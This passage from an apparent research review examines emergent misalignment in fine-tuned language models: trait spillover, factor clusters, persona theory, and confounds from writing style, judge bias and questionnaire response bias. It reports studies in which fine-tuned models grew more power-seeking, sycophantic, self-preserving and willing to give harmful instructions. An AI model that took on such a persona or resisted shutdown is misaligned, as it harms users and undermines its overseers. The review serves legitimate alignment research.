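A simple way to forecast spillover is to ignore which trait was trained. For example, one can predict how fine-tuning on narcissism will change a model's honesty by taking the average change in honesty across all the fine-tuning runs that targeted other traits.

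The average change, which Hunter and colleagues call drift, correlates with actual fine-tuning spillover at 0.58. System prompts that target the right trait have the same correlation, though the comparison is rough because system prompts exist for only two of the three models. A large part of spillover therefore doesn't depend on which trait the fine-tuning was meant to raise.

On average, fine-tuning runs made Qwen3.5-9B more inclined to claim sentience (+0.72), more willing to help with harmful requests (+0.56) and less caring toward the user (−0.99). The group also trained three copies of each model on data designed to raise no particular trait. This neutral training moved Qwen3.5-9B in the same directions, but less far (+0.15, +0.15 and −0.34). Across all its traits, the shifts were about half as large as typical spillover.

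The drift is back toward the base model. Across the 24 traits, it correlates at 0.88 with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B and its base model. Part of that could come from extreme scores moving toward the middle of the scale, but the correlation is still 0.72 after controlling for this. A natural explanation is that almost any fine-tuning weakens some of the effects of post-training, which fits the "unfiltered, not unaligned" account of the insecure-code model. Someone who fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on nearly anything, and then found that it claimed to be sentient, helped with harmful requests and showed less concern for its users, might well mistake a weakened version of the old persona for a new one.

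Drift also makes another result less alarming. Fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, averaged over the three models, but the average run on Qwen3.5-9B raised it by 0.56. Cooperation training also lowered caring about the user by 0.52, a smaller drop than is usual for Qwen3.5-9B.

Training a model to claim sentience seems to have a more specific effect. It raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a benign trait on a worrying one, and the rise appeared in all three models. The two traits also make sense together in one character, since someone who believes they have a mind may object to being switched off.

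### Method dependence and the persona selection model

The strong form of the persona selection model holds that training only supplies evidence about which character the Assistant is. If so, any method of raising narcissism should make narcissistic characters more likely, and the side effects should be the other traits narcissists tend to have. But the side effects vary systematically with the method. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the theory is right about the general direction, because models move along axes that partly resemble human personality, but is far from a complete explanation.

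A defender can reasonably answer that the evidence in the formal statement is the reply *y* to the request *x*, not a label like "narcissism", and that the methods supply different evidence. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers that Claude wrote, and everything else about those answers is evidence too, including their politeness, confidence and views on animals. In reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself, so they should resemble the existing Assistant's answers with one trait strengthened. A system prompt supplies an instruction, and a model that acts narcissistic because it was told to may just be obedient, much as in the educational version of the insecure-code experiment.

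A side experiment supports this reply. Using an earlier version of their data, the group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models, without targeting any trait. Llama's traits moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but for Nemotron the correlation was only 0.38, no better than chance. The text of an answer can evidently carry a good deal of information about the model that wrote it, beyond the trait a researcher had in mind.

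The base model provides more support. Showing a network examples in its prompt is conditioning, because the weights don't change. On the base model, eight examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on 50 examples from the same set produced similar side effects (0.67), as the theory predicts if fine-tuning works like conditioning. On the post-trained Qwen3.5-9B the figure was only 0.16, which is hard to reconcile with that idea. *The Persona Selection Model* itself calls equating fine-tuning with conditioning somewhat too strong, and it allows that post-training may add lightweight mechanisms, such as a filter on certain content or a simple router that picks which character to play. So Hunter and colleagues reject a strong form of the theory that its own proponents already doubted.

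Fine-tuning a fresh copy of a model on the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning could settle part of this dispute. If the side effects resemble those of reinforcement learning, the difference came from the text, and the persona selection model remains viable. If they resemble those of ordinary fine-tuning, the training procedure has effects of its own that reasoning about characters cannot predict.

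A theory that has to appeal to every detail of the training text is hard to use, though. Hunter's group gave Claude Opus 5.5 the definitions and test questions and asked it to forecast fine-tuning spillover under different theories, including persona theory. The forecasts' correlations with the results ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly beat letting Claude choose its own approach (0.34 to 0.35). Forecasts by the models themselves did worse, at about 0.24. Perhaps Claude applied persona theory badly, but so far, thinking in terms of characters hasn't made spillover easier to predict. Using another model's result as the forecast works about twice as well.

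### Three clusters of traits

When psychologists find that many traits rise and fall together, they usually use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could account for the correlations. A trait's loading on a factor, between −1 and 1, measures how closely the trait follows that factor. Hunter and colleagues treated each altered model like one person in a personality study. They had 73 to 89 altered models for each original model, scored on the 19 traits that correspond most closely to human psychology. Before the analysis, they subtracted each method's average spillover so that the overall shift a method produces couldn't create the clusters.

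Three factors came out, accounting for about half of the variance.

| Factor | Traits that load on it |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, acquiring resources 0.51 |
| Warmth | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, caring about animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, punitiveness −0.68, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
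| Principle | Honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

The factors' short names describe their strongest loadings and shouldn't carry much weight. Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics don't load much on any factor. The same factors appeared in all three models. Each model's factors had a similarity of at least 0.92 to the consensus of the other two, where 1 means identical, while scrambled data rarely exceeded 0.58.

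Narcissism and honesty fall on different factors. If all the changes came from one general tendency to be good or bad, the two traits would be at opposite ends of a single factor. Domingues and colleagues similarly found models with equal rates of misalignment but different mixtures of bad behavior.

The evidence for three factors is weaker for fine-tuning alone, however. When only the 14 to 18 runs per model that raised a trait by supervised fine-tuning are included, the standard check supports just one or two factors. The three factors appear when runs using prompts, examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are pooled, whereas emergent misalignment results from fine-tuning. The clusters also depend on which traits were chosen. Unlike human subjects who answer a questionnaire, the models were first pushed toward 24 chosen traits, and a different choice would have produced a different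 population.

### One dial or two characters

Suppose a single hidden quantity, *F*, controls a cluster and can be set anywhere from low to high. Each trait score is then a loading times *F* plus independent noise, and the correlation between two traits is the product of their loadings. In an invented example, the loadings are 0.9 for hostility, 0.8 for dishonesty, 0.7 for power-seeking and 0.6 for recklessness.

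| | Dishonesty | Power-seeking | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Dishonesty | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Power-seeking | | | 0.42 |

Now split the four traits into two pairs and multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. There are three ways to do this:

- hostility with dishonesty, and power-seeking with recklessness: 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
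- hostility with power-seeking, and dishonesty with recklessness: 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- hostility with recklessness, and dishonesty with power-seeking: 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

The three products have to agree, because each contains all four loadings exactly once. This is the tetrad condition, which the psychologist Charles Spearman used early in the twentieth century to argue for a single general factor of intelligence. Data can violate it. If hostile models were also dishonest for a reason unrelated to the dial, and this raised the correlation between hostility and dishonesty from 0.72 to 0.80, the product for that pairing would become 0.336 while the other two stayed the same. A single dial could then no longer explain the data.

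Suppose instead that there is no dial. Half of the models play a villain and the other half play a helper, and nothing lies in between. On the same standardized scales, the villain averages +0.9 on hostility, +0.8 on dishonesty, +0.7 on power-seeking and +0.6 on recklessness. The helper averages the same numbers with minus signs. Among the villains the traits are independent, so an unusually hostile villain is no more dishonest than any other, and the same goes for the helpers. The overall correlation between hostility and dishonesty is then

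½ · (0.9 × 0.8) + ½ · (−0.9 × −0.8) = 0.72.

That is exactly the figure from the dial. Every other correlation matches too, and so do the three products, so no analysis of the correlations can distinguish the two cases.

The result is an old one in the study of mental tests. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), credit it to Bartholomew in 1987 and to Molenaar and von Eye in *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994). In general, a model with *p* distinct types of people implies the same means, variances and covariances as a model with *p* − 1 continuous factors. Correlations alone therefore can't distinguish the five-factor model of personality, which describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, from a model with six types of people. By the same reasoning, the three factors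 that Hunter and colleagues found could equally be four characters.

### Looking at the distribution of scores

The distribution of scores can help distinguish the dial from the two characters. If *F* follows a bell curve, hostility scores form a single hump with most models near the middle. With two characters, they form clumps around +0.9 and −0.9, each with a standard deviation of only 0.44, leaving a gap between them. Recklessness scores would not show this gap, because their clumps at +0.6 and −0.6 have a standard deviation of 0.8 and blur into one hump. Averaging the four traits helps a lot. If the noise is also bell-shaped, about 24% of models on the dial have an average within 0.25 of the midpoint, compared with about 6% with two characters.

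Researchers can also fit both kinds of model to the full distribution of the data. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) analyzes fitting a two-type model to data that come from one normally distributed factor. The fitted model gets the variances right but underestimates the covariances, so the two kinds of model are not equivalent when fitted to the full distribution.

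Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, showed that the usual practice can go badly wrong. They simulated 200 sets of answers to a ten-question survey from four unrelated groups of respondents, with no underlying scale. A single factor fitted the data almost perfectly by conventional standards. When they compared it with models that allowed for separate groups, the four-group model did best and put 98% of the simulated respondents in the right group. They then gave 548 real people a questionnaire made of invented adjectives such as "cethonit". One factor again fitted almost perfectly, but the answers came from three habits of using the scale, such as always choosing the middle. Answers that cluster together therefore need not reflect a persona, and in language models response bias could produce such clusters just as easily.

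To apply this to language models, one has to decide what each dot in the plot represents. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor that explains differences between people may have no counterpart inside any one of them. Suppose that people at a certain level of intelligence get a question right 70% of the time. Each of them might have a 70% chance on any given attempt, or 70% of them might always get it right and the others never. Nobody can find out which is true of people, because one would have to ask the same person repeatedly and erase their memory each time. This can be tested with a language model, since it starts each new conversation with no memory of the last.

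The distinction matters for emergent misalignment. The models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained covered almost the full range of rates of unsafe answers, so misalignment seems to vary by degree. But a model could reach a rate of 30% by being mildly reckless in every conversation or thoroughly reckless in three out of ten, and a plot with one dot per model would look the same in both cases.

A spillover matrix can't settle the matter either. Each trait has its own test questions, and each cell averages over all of them, so the matrix doesn't show whether a model lied and threatened someone in the same conversations. Researchers would have to score several traits within the same conversation and repeat this many times. If a few conversations were bad on every trait at once and the rest were ordinary, that would be good evidence of a switch. Judges that score from 0 to 100 can mislead here,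 because if a judge gives mostly very low and very high scores, the results will form two clumps even when the model's behavior varies smoothly, like a dial.

### Comparison with human traits

If models learned about character from human writing, their traits should be linked roughly as human traits are. Hunter and colleagues tested this by using personality psychology to build a grid of expected spillover between traits. In people, for example, honesty and humility go with less narcissism, and narcissism goes with a desire for power. The expected spillover had a correlation of 0.32 with the actual effects of fine-tuning.

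That correlation is weak, but the ceiling is only about 0.69, the level at which the three models' fine-tuning grids agree with each other. Human psychology therefore captures something like half of the predictable part. For the pairs of traits most strongly linked in people, the correlation rose to 0.41.

The "human" grid is somewhat suspect because no human data went into it directly. Claude Opus 5.5 read a written summary of published findings, assigned each trait loadings on six broad factors by hand, and used those loadings to compute the expected spillover. The 0.32 therefore partly reflects Claude's judgment, and Claude did just as well when it guessed without using any psychology.

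The grid's mistakes are more informative than the average. It predicted that training on cooperation would make the models kinder and less punitive, but the training made them less kind and more punitive. It predicted that training on certainty, meaning confidence in one's own positions, would have roughly no effect on agreeableness, but agreeableness fell by 2.2, an enormous drop. Forecasts for narcissism and power-seeking were decent, while those for self-preservation were worse than having no forecast (−0.14), perhaps because people differ so little in their desire to stay alive.

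By contrast, other researchers have found that language models show human patterns in exaggerated form. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that openness and extraversion correlate at 0.94 in language models, against 0.43 in a large meta-analysis of people. For openness and neuroticism, the figures are −0.96 and −0.17. The correlations for all ten pairs of the Big Five traits have the same sign as in people, and nine are stronger. The exception is conscientiousness and agreeableness, at 0.37 against 0.43.

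We can test these numbers against Spearman's condition by forming the three products as before for openness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In people the products are −0.155, −0.076 and −0.044, so the largest in magnitude is three and a half times the smallest. In the language models they are −0.82, −0.76 and −0.61, a ratio of only 1.3. Neither group meets the condition, but the models come much closer to varying along a single dimension, with a sociable, curious, pleasant and calm personality at one end and its opposite at the other. That dimension could reflect a crude idea of a good person, or a habit of giving the flattering answer on questionnaires.

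Traits that move together when someone changes a prompt may still be separable inside the network. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used steering to change Big Five traits largely independently.

### What would favor a persona over a good–bad factor

Nearly every finding so far could be explained by the model becoming generally worse, with all its vices increasing and its virtues decreasing. For a persona to be the better explanation, it has to correctly predict something that general decline does not. The best tests are characters that combine a vice with something most people would count as a virtue. A con artist persona, for example, should make a model more charming as well as more dishonest.

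| Trait | General shift toward bad | Con artist | Embittered critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Up | Up | Unchanged |
| Flattery | Up | Up | Down |
| Warm manner | Down | Up | Down |
| Spite | Up | Unchanged | Up |

If a fine-tuned model lied more and was also warmer, a general shift toward bad behavior would be hard to accept as the explanation. The same combination would be strong evidence of a persona if it appeared when researchers increased lying with examples, when they increased it with rewards, and when they increased flattery instead. A single run with an odd profile is much weaker evidence, because some odd combinations will appear by chance in a grid of 552 cells.

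The grandiosity factor is the closest thing to a persona in Hunter's results. People may flatter out of kindness and a dislike of conflict, or to get ahead. In all three models, sycophancy went with narcissism, power-seeking and a taste for risk, and not with agreeableness. This resembles a recognizable type, the ambitious courtier, but a factor is a direction along which models vary, whereas a character is a particular combination of positions on all the factors. There is little evidence that such combinations recur. Prompting and fine-tuning agree at 0.58, no better than the forecast that ignores the target, so researchers would need to subtract the drift to see whether anything specific is left.

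The asymmetry of spillover between traits might be better evidence for characters. Correlations are symmetric, so if human-style correlations fully explained the spillover, raising trait A would affect trait B about as much as raising B affects A. This holds fairly well for reinforcement learning, where the effects in the two directions correlate at 0.56, but poorly for supervised fine-tuning, where they correlate at 0.18. Training a model to be spiteful raised its compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, its punitiveness by 0.65 and its power-seeking by 0.43. Training it to seek power raised spitefulness by only 0.12, and training it to be narcissistic did not change spitefulness.

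A model that infers a character from its training examples would show this kind of asymmetry. Most spiteful people are punitive and would help someone take revenge, while plenty of ambitious people bear no grudges, so you can infer more about someone from their spite than from their ambition. Similarly, training a model to be honest and humble lowered its narcissism by 0.59, but training it to be narcissistic lowered its honesty by only 0.08. Another possible explanation is that the examples of spite happened to display several vices at once, since no written answer shows exactly one trait. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

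## Ruling out writing style and response bias

Nearly every trait score described so far came from a judge model rating an answer. If the judge is reacting to a rougher writing style, the scores for hostility, selfishness and recklessness can all rise together. Drift toward the subject matter of the training data, shorter answers, or a habit of choosing the highest option on every scale can have a similar effect. In each case, one mundane cause shifts several measurements at once, and the result looks like a persona.

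### Training on a style alone

Fine-tuning a model on style alone would show how much style can change its behavior. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* came close to this. It collected factual answers on Wikipedia topics, had a language model rewrite them with frequent swearing but the same facts, and kept only the rewrites that passed checks by two models for hostility and speculation. It then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the remaining examples, about 2,000 in total.

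The author then asked the model the eight insecure-code questions, had a judge rate the answers, and read the 75 with the worst ratings. Only 10 were clearly malicious, and 2 more were selfish. In one of the others, the model replied to "hey I feel bored" by swearing at the user and asking what exactly was boring. In another, it used its one wish to ask for an FBI file about the band The Doors. Both answers scored 0 out of 100, even though the judge's instructions said that profanity doesn't count as misalignment.

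So most of the apparent malice in this sample came from the judge reacting to profanity. The 10 malicious answers still need explaining, since the comparison model gave none. The author thinks the model had become the type of person who swears a lot. Its opinions may also have changed. Many of its answers about ruling the world proposed far-left policies such as extreme redistribution of wealth, and swearing doesn't imply any particular politics. But we can't call that a shift without knowing how often the comparison model proposed the same things.

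The same author later compared steering directions from six fine-tuned versions of this Llama model. The profanity direction had a cosine similarity of −0.24 with the direction for bad medical advice, so the two kinds of training change the model in different ways. But the profanity direction had a similarity of 0.41 with the direction from a model trained on openly malicious replies. Malicious training seems to produce a fair amount of the same rough manner, so a judge is most likely to inflate the scores of malicious models.

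Training data can also be odd in content without being harmful. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and similar matters. The model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the original evaluation questions. A control dataset that expressed popular tastes in the same contexts and with the same force produced notably less misalignment, so the form of the answers can't explain the difference. A commenter asked whether the model had learned to say evil things or only unpopular ones, and proposed testing it on opinions that are unpopular but harmless, such as that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. That is a good test because only a contrarian would have a reason to keep giving the unpopular answer.

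*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* went further, training the small model GPT-4.1-nano on 200 harmless answers with a toilet theme, such as advising the owner of a new cat to buy a litter box. The trained model occasionally gave harmful answers, including one that encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions gave fewer. However, the original model found the toilet answers much more surprising. Its initial loss, which measures how improbable it finds the training text, was about 6 nats (units of natural logarithm) compared with about 3 for the control, so training had to change it more. Owain Evans, a co-author of the insecure-code study, also pointed out under the post that fine-tuning on benign data can itself produce 1–2% misalignment on these questions. Misalignment rates of a few percent are therefore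 hard to interpret without a control dataset that is just as surprising to the original model.

Researchers can also keep the harmful content the same and vary the style. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes 18,447 conversations containing risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the replies rewritten in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or poetry. Simple programs can check for German and capitals, so those style scores don't depend on the judge that scores harm. If misalignment were a by-product of one style, it should appear with some of these styles and not others.

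### Identical words, different speakers

Another approach keeps the text fixed and looks at the model's activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied it to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral instruction that doesn't describe any speaker. This fixes the text.
2. The model processes that answer twice. In one pass, the system prompt describes a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance. In the other, it describes a writer who gives carefully cautious and helpful guidance.
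3. At each layer, Nadaf averages the activations over the words of the answer and subtracts one average from the other.

The answer is the same in both passes, token for token, so the difference must come from the prompt's description of the writer, not from the answer's vocabulary, length or content.

Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and at 24 layers, which gave 288 difference vectors per domain. For each domain, he then kept the four directions that best summarize these vectors, which define a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

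To compare two domains, let *U* and *V* be matrices whose four columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace. The overlap is

(1/4) · ‖*U*ᵀ*V*‖² = average of cos² θ over the four principal angles θ between the subspaces,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces of this size would score 4/5120, or about 0.0008. The persona subspaces averaged 0.513 across the six pairs of domains, and no pair fell below 0.479. Evidently the model represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way, even before fine-tuning.

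Nadaf repeated the procedure with descriptions of style, such as formal versus casual or terse versus florid, and of topic. The topic subspaces overlapped at 0.455. The style subspaces overlapped at 0.801, well above the figure for personas, so the persona result could be read as just a weaker version of a style effect.

But raw overlap measures how little a contrast depends on the domain. Formal writing differs from casual writing in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code, while reckless medical advice and reckless code have less in common. Style can therefore be more consistent across domains than persona without the two being the same. Nadaf's containment test checks more directly whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions. He merged the four domain subspaces of each kind into an eight-dimensional core and measured the overlap between cores. The persona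 core overlapped the style core at 0.182 and the topic core at 0.097. Before seeing the results, he had decided to treat persona as distinct only if both figures were below 0.30 and persona overlapped itself across domains at least twice as much as it overlapped style. It overlapped itself 2.8 times as much.

About 82% of the persona core therefore lies outside the style core, but the overlap of about 0.18 is still far above the 0.0016 expected by chance. The overlap is an average over eight squared cosines, so their sum is about 1.46, and Nadaf reports that only one or two of the eight are appreciable. If two directions carry nearly all of the overlap, their squared cosines average about 0.7. One or two of the persona directions are therefore largely stylistic, and the others hardly at all. If those one or two happened to be the ones that drive harmful answers, the 82% would do little to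 rule out writing style as the explanation.

Some entanglement between style and behavior is expected. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) analyzed how two models represent a range of personas and found that the first axis tracks behavioral constraint, the second identity, and the third stylistic habits such as emoji and capital letters. Changing a model's style can also change its behavior. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic…* (2025) reports that models trained this way become more sycophantic and less reliable. An analysis that removed everything associated with warmth would therefore also remove some real sycophancy and understate the change in behavior.

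The larger limitation of Nadaf's extraction is that it relies on a single contrast between reckless, harmful writers and cautious, helpful ones, which is closer to a trait than to a character with various beliefs and values. The neutral answer also probably sounds more like the cautious writer, so part of the difference may come from a mismatch between the description and the text. Nadaf notes that different style prompts could put the boundary elsewhere, and that none of this shows the model would act on the description. The evidence that the subspace affects behavior comes from separate experiments in which he removed it during fine-tuning or injected it into the original model.

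### In character or merely wrong

A model might also seem malicious because training on thousands of wrong answers taught it that wrong answers are acceptable. It could then give harmful advice on many subjects without any change of character. Su and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from a change of character by training on two datasets with the same kinds of questions, about health, careers and car maintenance, but different answers. The answers in one dataset were merely incorrect. GPT-5 wrote the answers in the other after being told to be an evil assistant with "malicious intent".

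The evil answers made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B strongly misaligned, while the incorrect ones left misalignment near zero. On a standard knowledge test, the incorrect answers lowered accuracy and the evil ones barely affected it. The misalignment therefore doesn't look like a side effect of damaged knowledge.

An obvious objection is that the judge's criteria matched the content of the evil dataset. The misalignment score counted an answer only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts, and it deliberately excluded answers that were merely incorrect. A model that imitated the evil examples would score high, and one that imitated the incorrect examples would score low, even if neither had a hidden character. Domingues and colleagues have a sensible rule for this. When a dataset directly trains one of their eight behaviors, they report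 that behavior as a check that training worked and don't count it as emergent misalignment.

One of Su's experiments escapes the objection. Su and colleagues also had GPT-5 write a sycophantic dataset and a "hallucinating" one full of confident fabrications, neither of which targeted malice or a willingness to help with crimes. They then gave each trained model harmful requests framed to suit its character. The models trained on fabrications supplied usable harmful instructions 72–81% of the time and the sycophantic ones 45–56%, while the original models almost never did. But Su and colleagues compared the trained models with the same models before fine-tuning, and Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on almost any trait made it more willing to help with harmful requests. A model fine-tuned on ordinary health advice, with the same prompts, would be a much better baseline.

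It is also unclear whether the near-zero result for incorrect advice generalizes. Wang and colleagues found that wrong advice in a variety of fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct advice in the same fields did not, and Su's group took its incorrect answers from that work. Differences between the models or the judges may explain the discrepancy. Character and content are also not fully separate, because under the persona selection model, consistently wrong advice is itself evidence about what sort of person is giving it.

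### Length, thresholds and judges

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how easily a surface property can pass for a change in disposition. The researchers made models misaligned by narrow fine-tuning and then trained them on aligned examples. A handful of these examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but most of that effect came from the length of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment may partly reflect such artifacts. Nadaf objects that the difference in length was in the safe answers generated for this experiment, so it undermines the apparent cure and not the original misalignment, and he seems right on that narrower point.

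According to *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), judge models tend to give higher scores to long, authoritative and fluent answers, whether or not the content is better. Domingues and colleagues reduce the problem by giving each behavior its own scoring instructions. Two judges from different developers score every answer. The researchers compute the change from the original model separately for each judge before averaging, so it doesn't matter if one judge is harsher. They also treat refusals differently by behavior. A refusal is a good answer to a dangerous request, but it gives no information about sycophancy, so they leave refusals out of the sycophancy rate.

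Another option is to skip the judge at test time. For each test question, Nadaf selects two ready-made answers of similar length, one misaligned and one aligned, and computes

*M* = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

from the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Both answers come from the same group of misaligned models, so if fine-tuning only teaches a model to write like that group, both probabilities should rise and *M* should change little. This also gets around a crude feature of his judge, which used only about ten distinct scores, so that a misalignment rate mostly counted how often it wrote one particular number.

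Log-probabilities can also mislead. Harmful training data from four domains raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128 nats on average, but harmless data with the same amount of text and the same spread of domains raised it by 115, so about nine-tenths of the increase did not depend on the data being harmful. Without a benign control, anyone looking only at the misaligned answers would have mistaken the effect of learning ordinary advice for a dramatic change of character.

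### Reverse-keyed questions

Personality questionnaires have no judge to mislead, but the model's answering habits can still bias the results. For example, a questionnaire might include the statements "I worry a lot" and "I am relaxed", each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who agrees with both shows a tendency to agree but gives no information about their anxiety. Psychologists call the first statement forward-keyed and the second reverse-keyed, and a questionnaire needs both kinds to distinguish a trait from an answering habit.

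Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write each answer as

*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε,

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, *b* the response bias and ε noise. The sign *k* is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. If *F* and *R* are a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item, the trait estimate is *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and the bias estimate is (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

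| Respondent | "I worry a lot" | "I am relaxed" | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 (the midpoint) | +1 |
| Somewhat anxious, tends to agree | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

A questionnaire made up only of statements like the first would give the second respondent a 4 for anxiety.

The same logic applies to a whole population. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* will have a low *R*. If they differ mainly in bias, *F* and *R* will rise together. The group gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 language models and compared them with 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation ρ between *F* and *R* was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. The share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16%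 for people and 81–90% for models.

Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations remained positive without them. Difficulty with negated sentences wasn't the cause either, since reverse-keyed items without negation gave almost the same results. The bias wasn't simply eagerness to please, because some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found the same split on yes-or-no questions, even in current reasoning models. It also cites a remedy from earlier work on classification that takes little compute, which is to measure the probability a model gives each answer when the input has no content, and then divide its probabilities on real questions by those values.

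Agreement among a scale's items is a poor guide to its quality when the scale is given to a language model, although psychologists usually rely on it with people. Meyer and colleagues looked at 29 questionnaires and tasks and found that the average correlation between items in models' answers fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (*r* = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). Internal consistency looked excellent on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items and was near zero on balanced ones. So a fine-tuned model's consistent answers to 20 questions about malice are weak evidence of malice if all 20 are keyed in the same direction.

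Response bias can also affect a model's choices between actions. If the risky option in a set of gambles is always B, a model that prefers the letter B will look like a risk-taker, so the researcher has to put the risky option under A half the time. On the balanced tasks in Meyer's set, the models' choices no longer looked consistent.

These results concern differences between models as their developers released them. Developers train most assistants to behave similarly, which leaves fewer trait differences to detect. So even if bias accounts for a large share of the differences between models, a given model may still have dispositions. On average, the bias was about half as large in the ten proprietary models as in the open ones, though still larger than in the average person. To apply the method to emergent misalignment, researchers could compute the trait and bias estimates before and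 after fine-tuning. If only the bias estimate changed, that would be good evidence that the new "persona" is a change in how the model answers questionnaires.

Some response habits would still be mistaken for traits. After insecure-code training, Costa and Vicente's GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale in most of its answers. If a mildly anxious respondent who answers 4 to a question and 2 to its reverse picks up this habit, the answers become 5 and 1. The estimated bias stays at zero while the estimated trait rises from 4 to 5, just as if the respondent had become more anxious. A preference for flattering answers would also be missed, because reversing the question reverses which answer is flattering. This preference may explain the exaggerated links among the Big Five that Sandhan and colleagues found in language models. Blanket agreement would tend to raise neuroticism along with the pleasant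 traits, but in their data neuroticism moved sharply the other way.

### Differences that outlast response bias

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked whether anything distinctive about a model survives once response bias is gone. They had ten open models rate about 107,000 words on 14 scales, such as how emotionally arousing or how moral each word is, with five repetitions of each rating. They then split each rating into

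*y* = μ + τ(word) + β(model) + ι(word, model) + ε.

Here μ is the overall average, τ is what all the models agree on about a word, β is a model's tendency to give higher or lower ratings overall, and ι is its peculiar view of that word. On average, ι accounted for 16.9% of the variation, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. In simulated data without such peculiarities, ι never accounted for more than 0.033%. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also 1.7 to 3.4 times easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other 13 scales than from those of other models.

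So models do differ in ways that a general answering habit can't explain. These differences are not enough to establish a persona, because an unusual rating of the word "velvet" implies little else about a model, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether such quirks predict behavior. Their method may also remove too much. A model that considers everything a little immoral would show up in β, as would a model that merely favors low numbers. The word scales have no reverse-keyed version to tell the two apart, and β was especially large on the morality scale. Researchers who apply this decomposition to a fine-tuned model should therefore not discard β as bias, because it would also capture a character that is hostile to everyone.

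### What the controls leave standing

Harmful answers to open questions are harder to attribute to style or response bias than questionnaire scores are. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless replies to the same prompts as in the harmful data, the models showed hardly any misalignment. In Nadaf's experiment with four domains, the judge marked 26.9% of answers as misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful data and 1.0% after fine-tuning on matched harmless data. Topic, question format and the general effects of fine-tuning can't explain these gaps. Style could still explain at least part of them, because harmful and harmless replies may differ in tone.

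The educational control from the insecure-code experiment used the same replies without making GPT-4o broadly misaligned, so it also rules out their register, length and format as the cause of the misalignment.

That control doesn't work on every model, however. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the educational version, the reverse of the expected order. At the first training step, the insecure data pushed the model toward misaligned answers more strongly than the educational data, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared. In a model of this size, a misalignment rate of a few percent could easily be a general effect of fine-tuning.

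## Whether the model's self-description fits its behavior

If harmful fine-tuning gives a model a new persona, the model's description of itself should change along with its behavior, and the two should fit together. A character usually has some view of itself. A con artist knows that he cheats people, for example, while a fanatic believes that he is saving them. A model that has only picked up a rougher style has no reason to describe itself differently. If asked whether it is good or evil, it should give the same answer as before, perhaps in cruder language.

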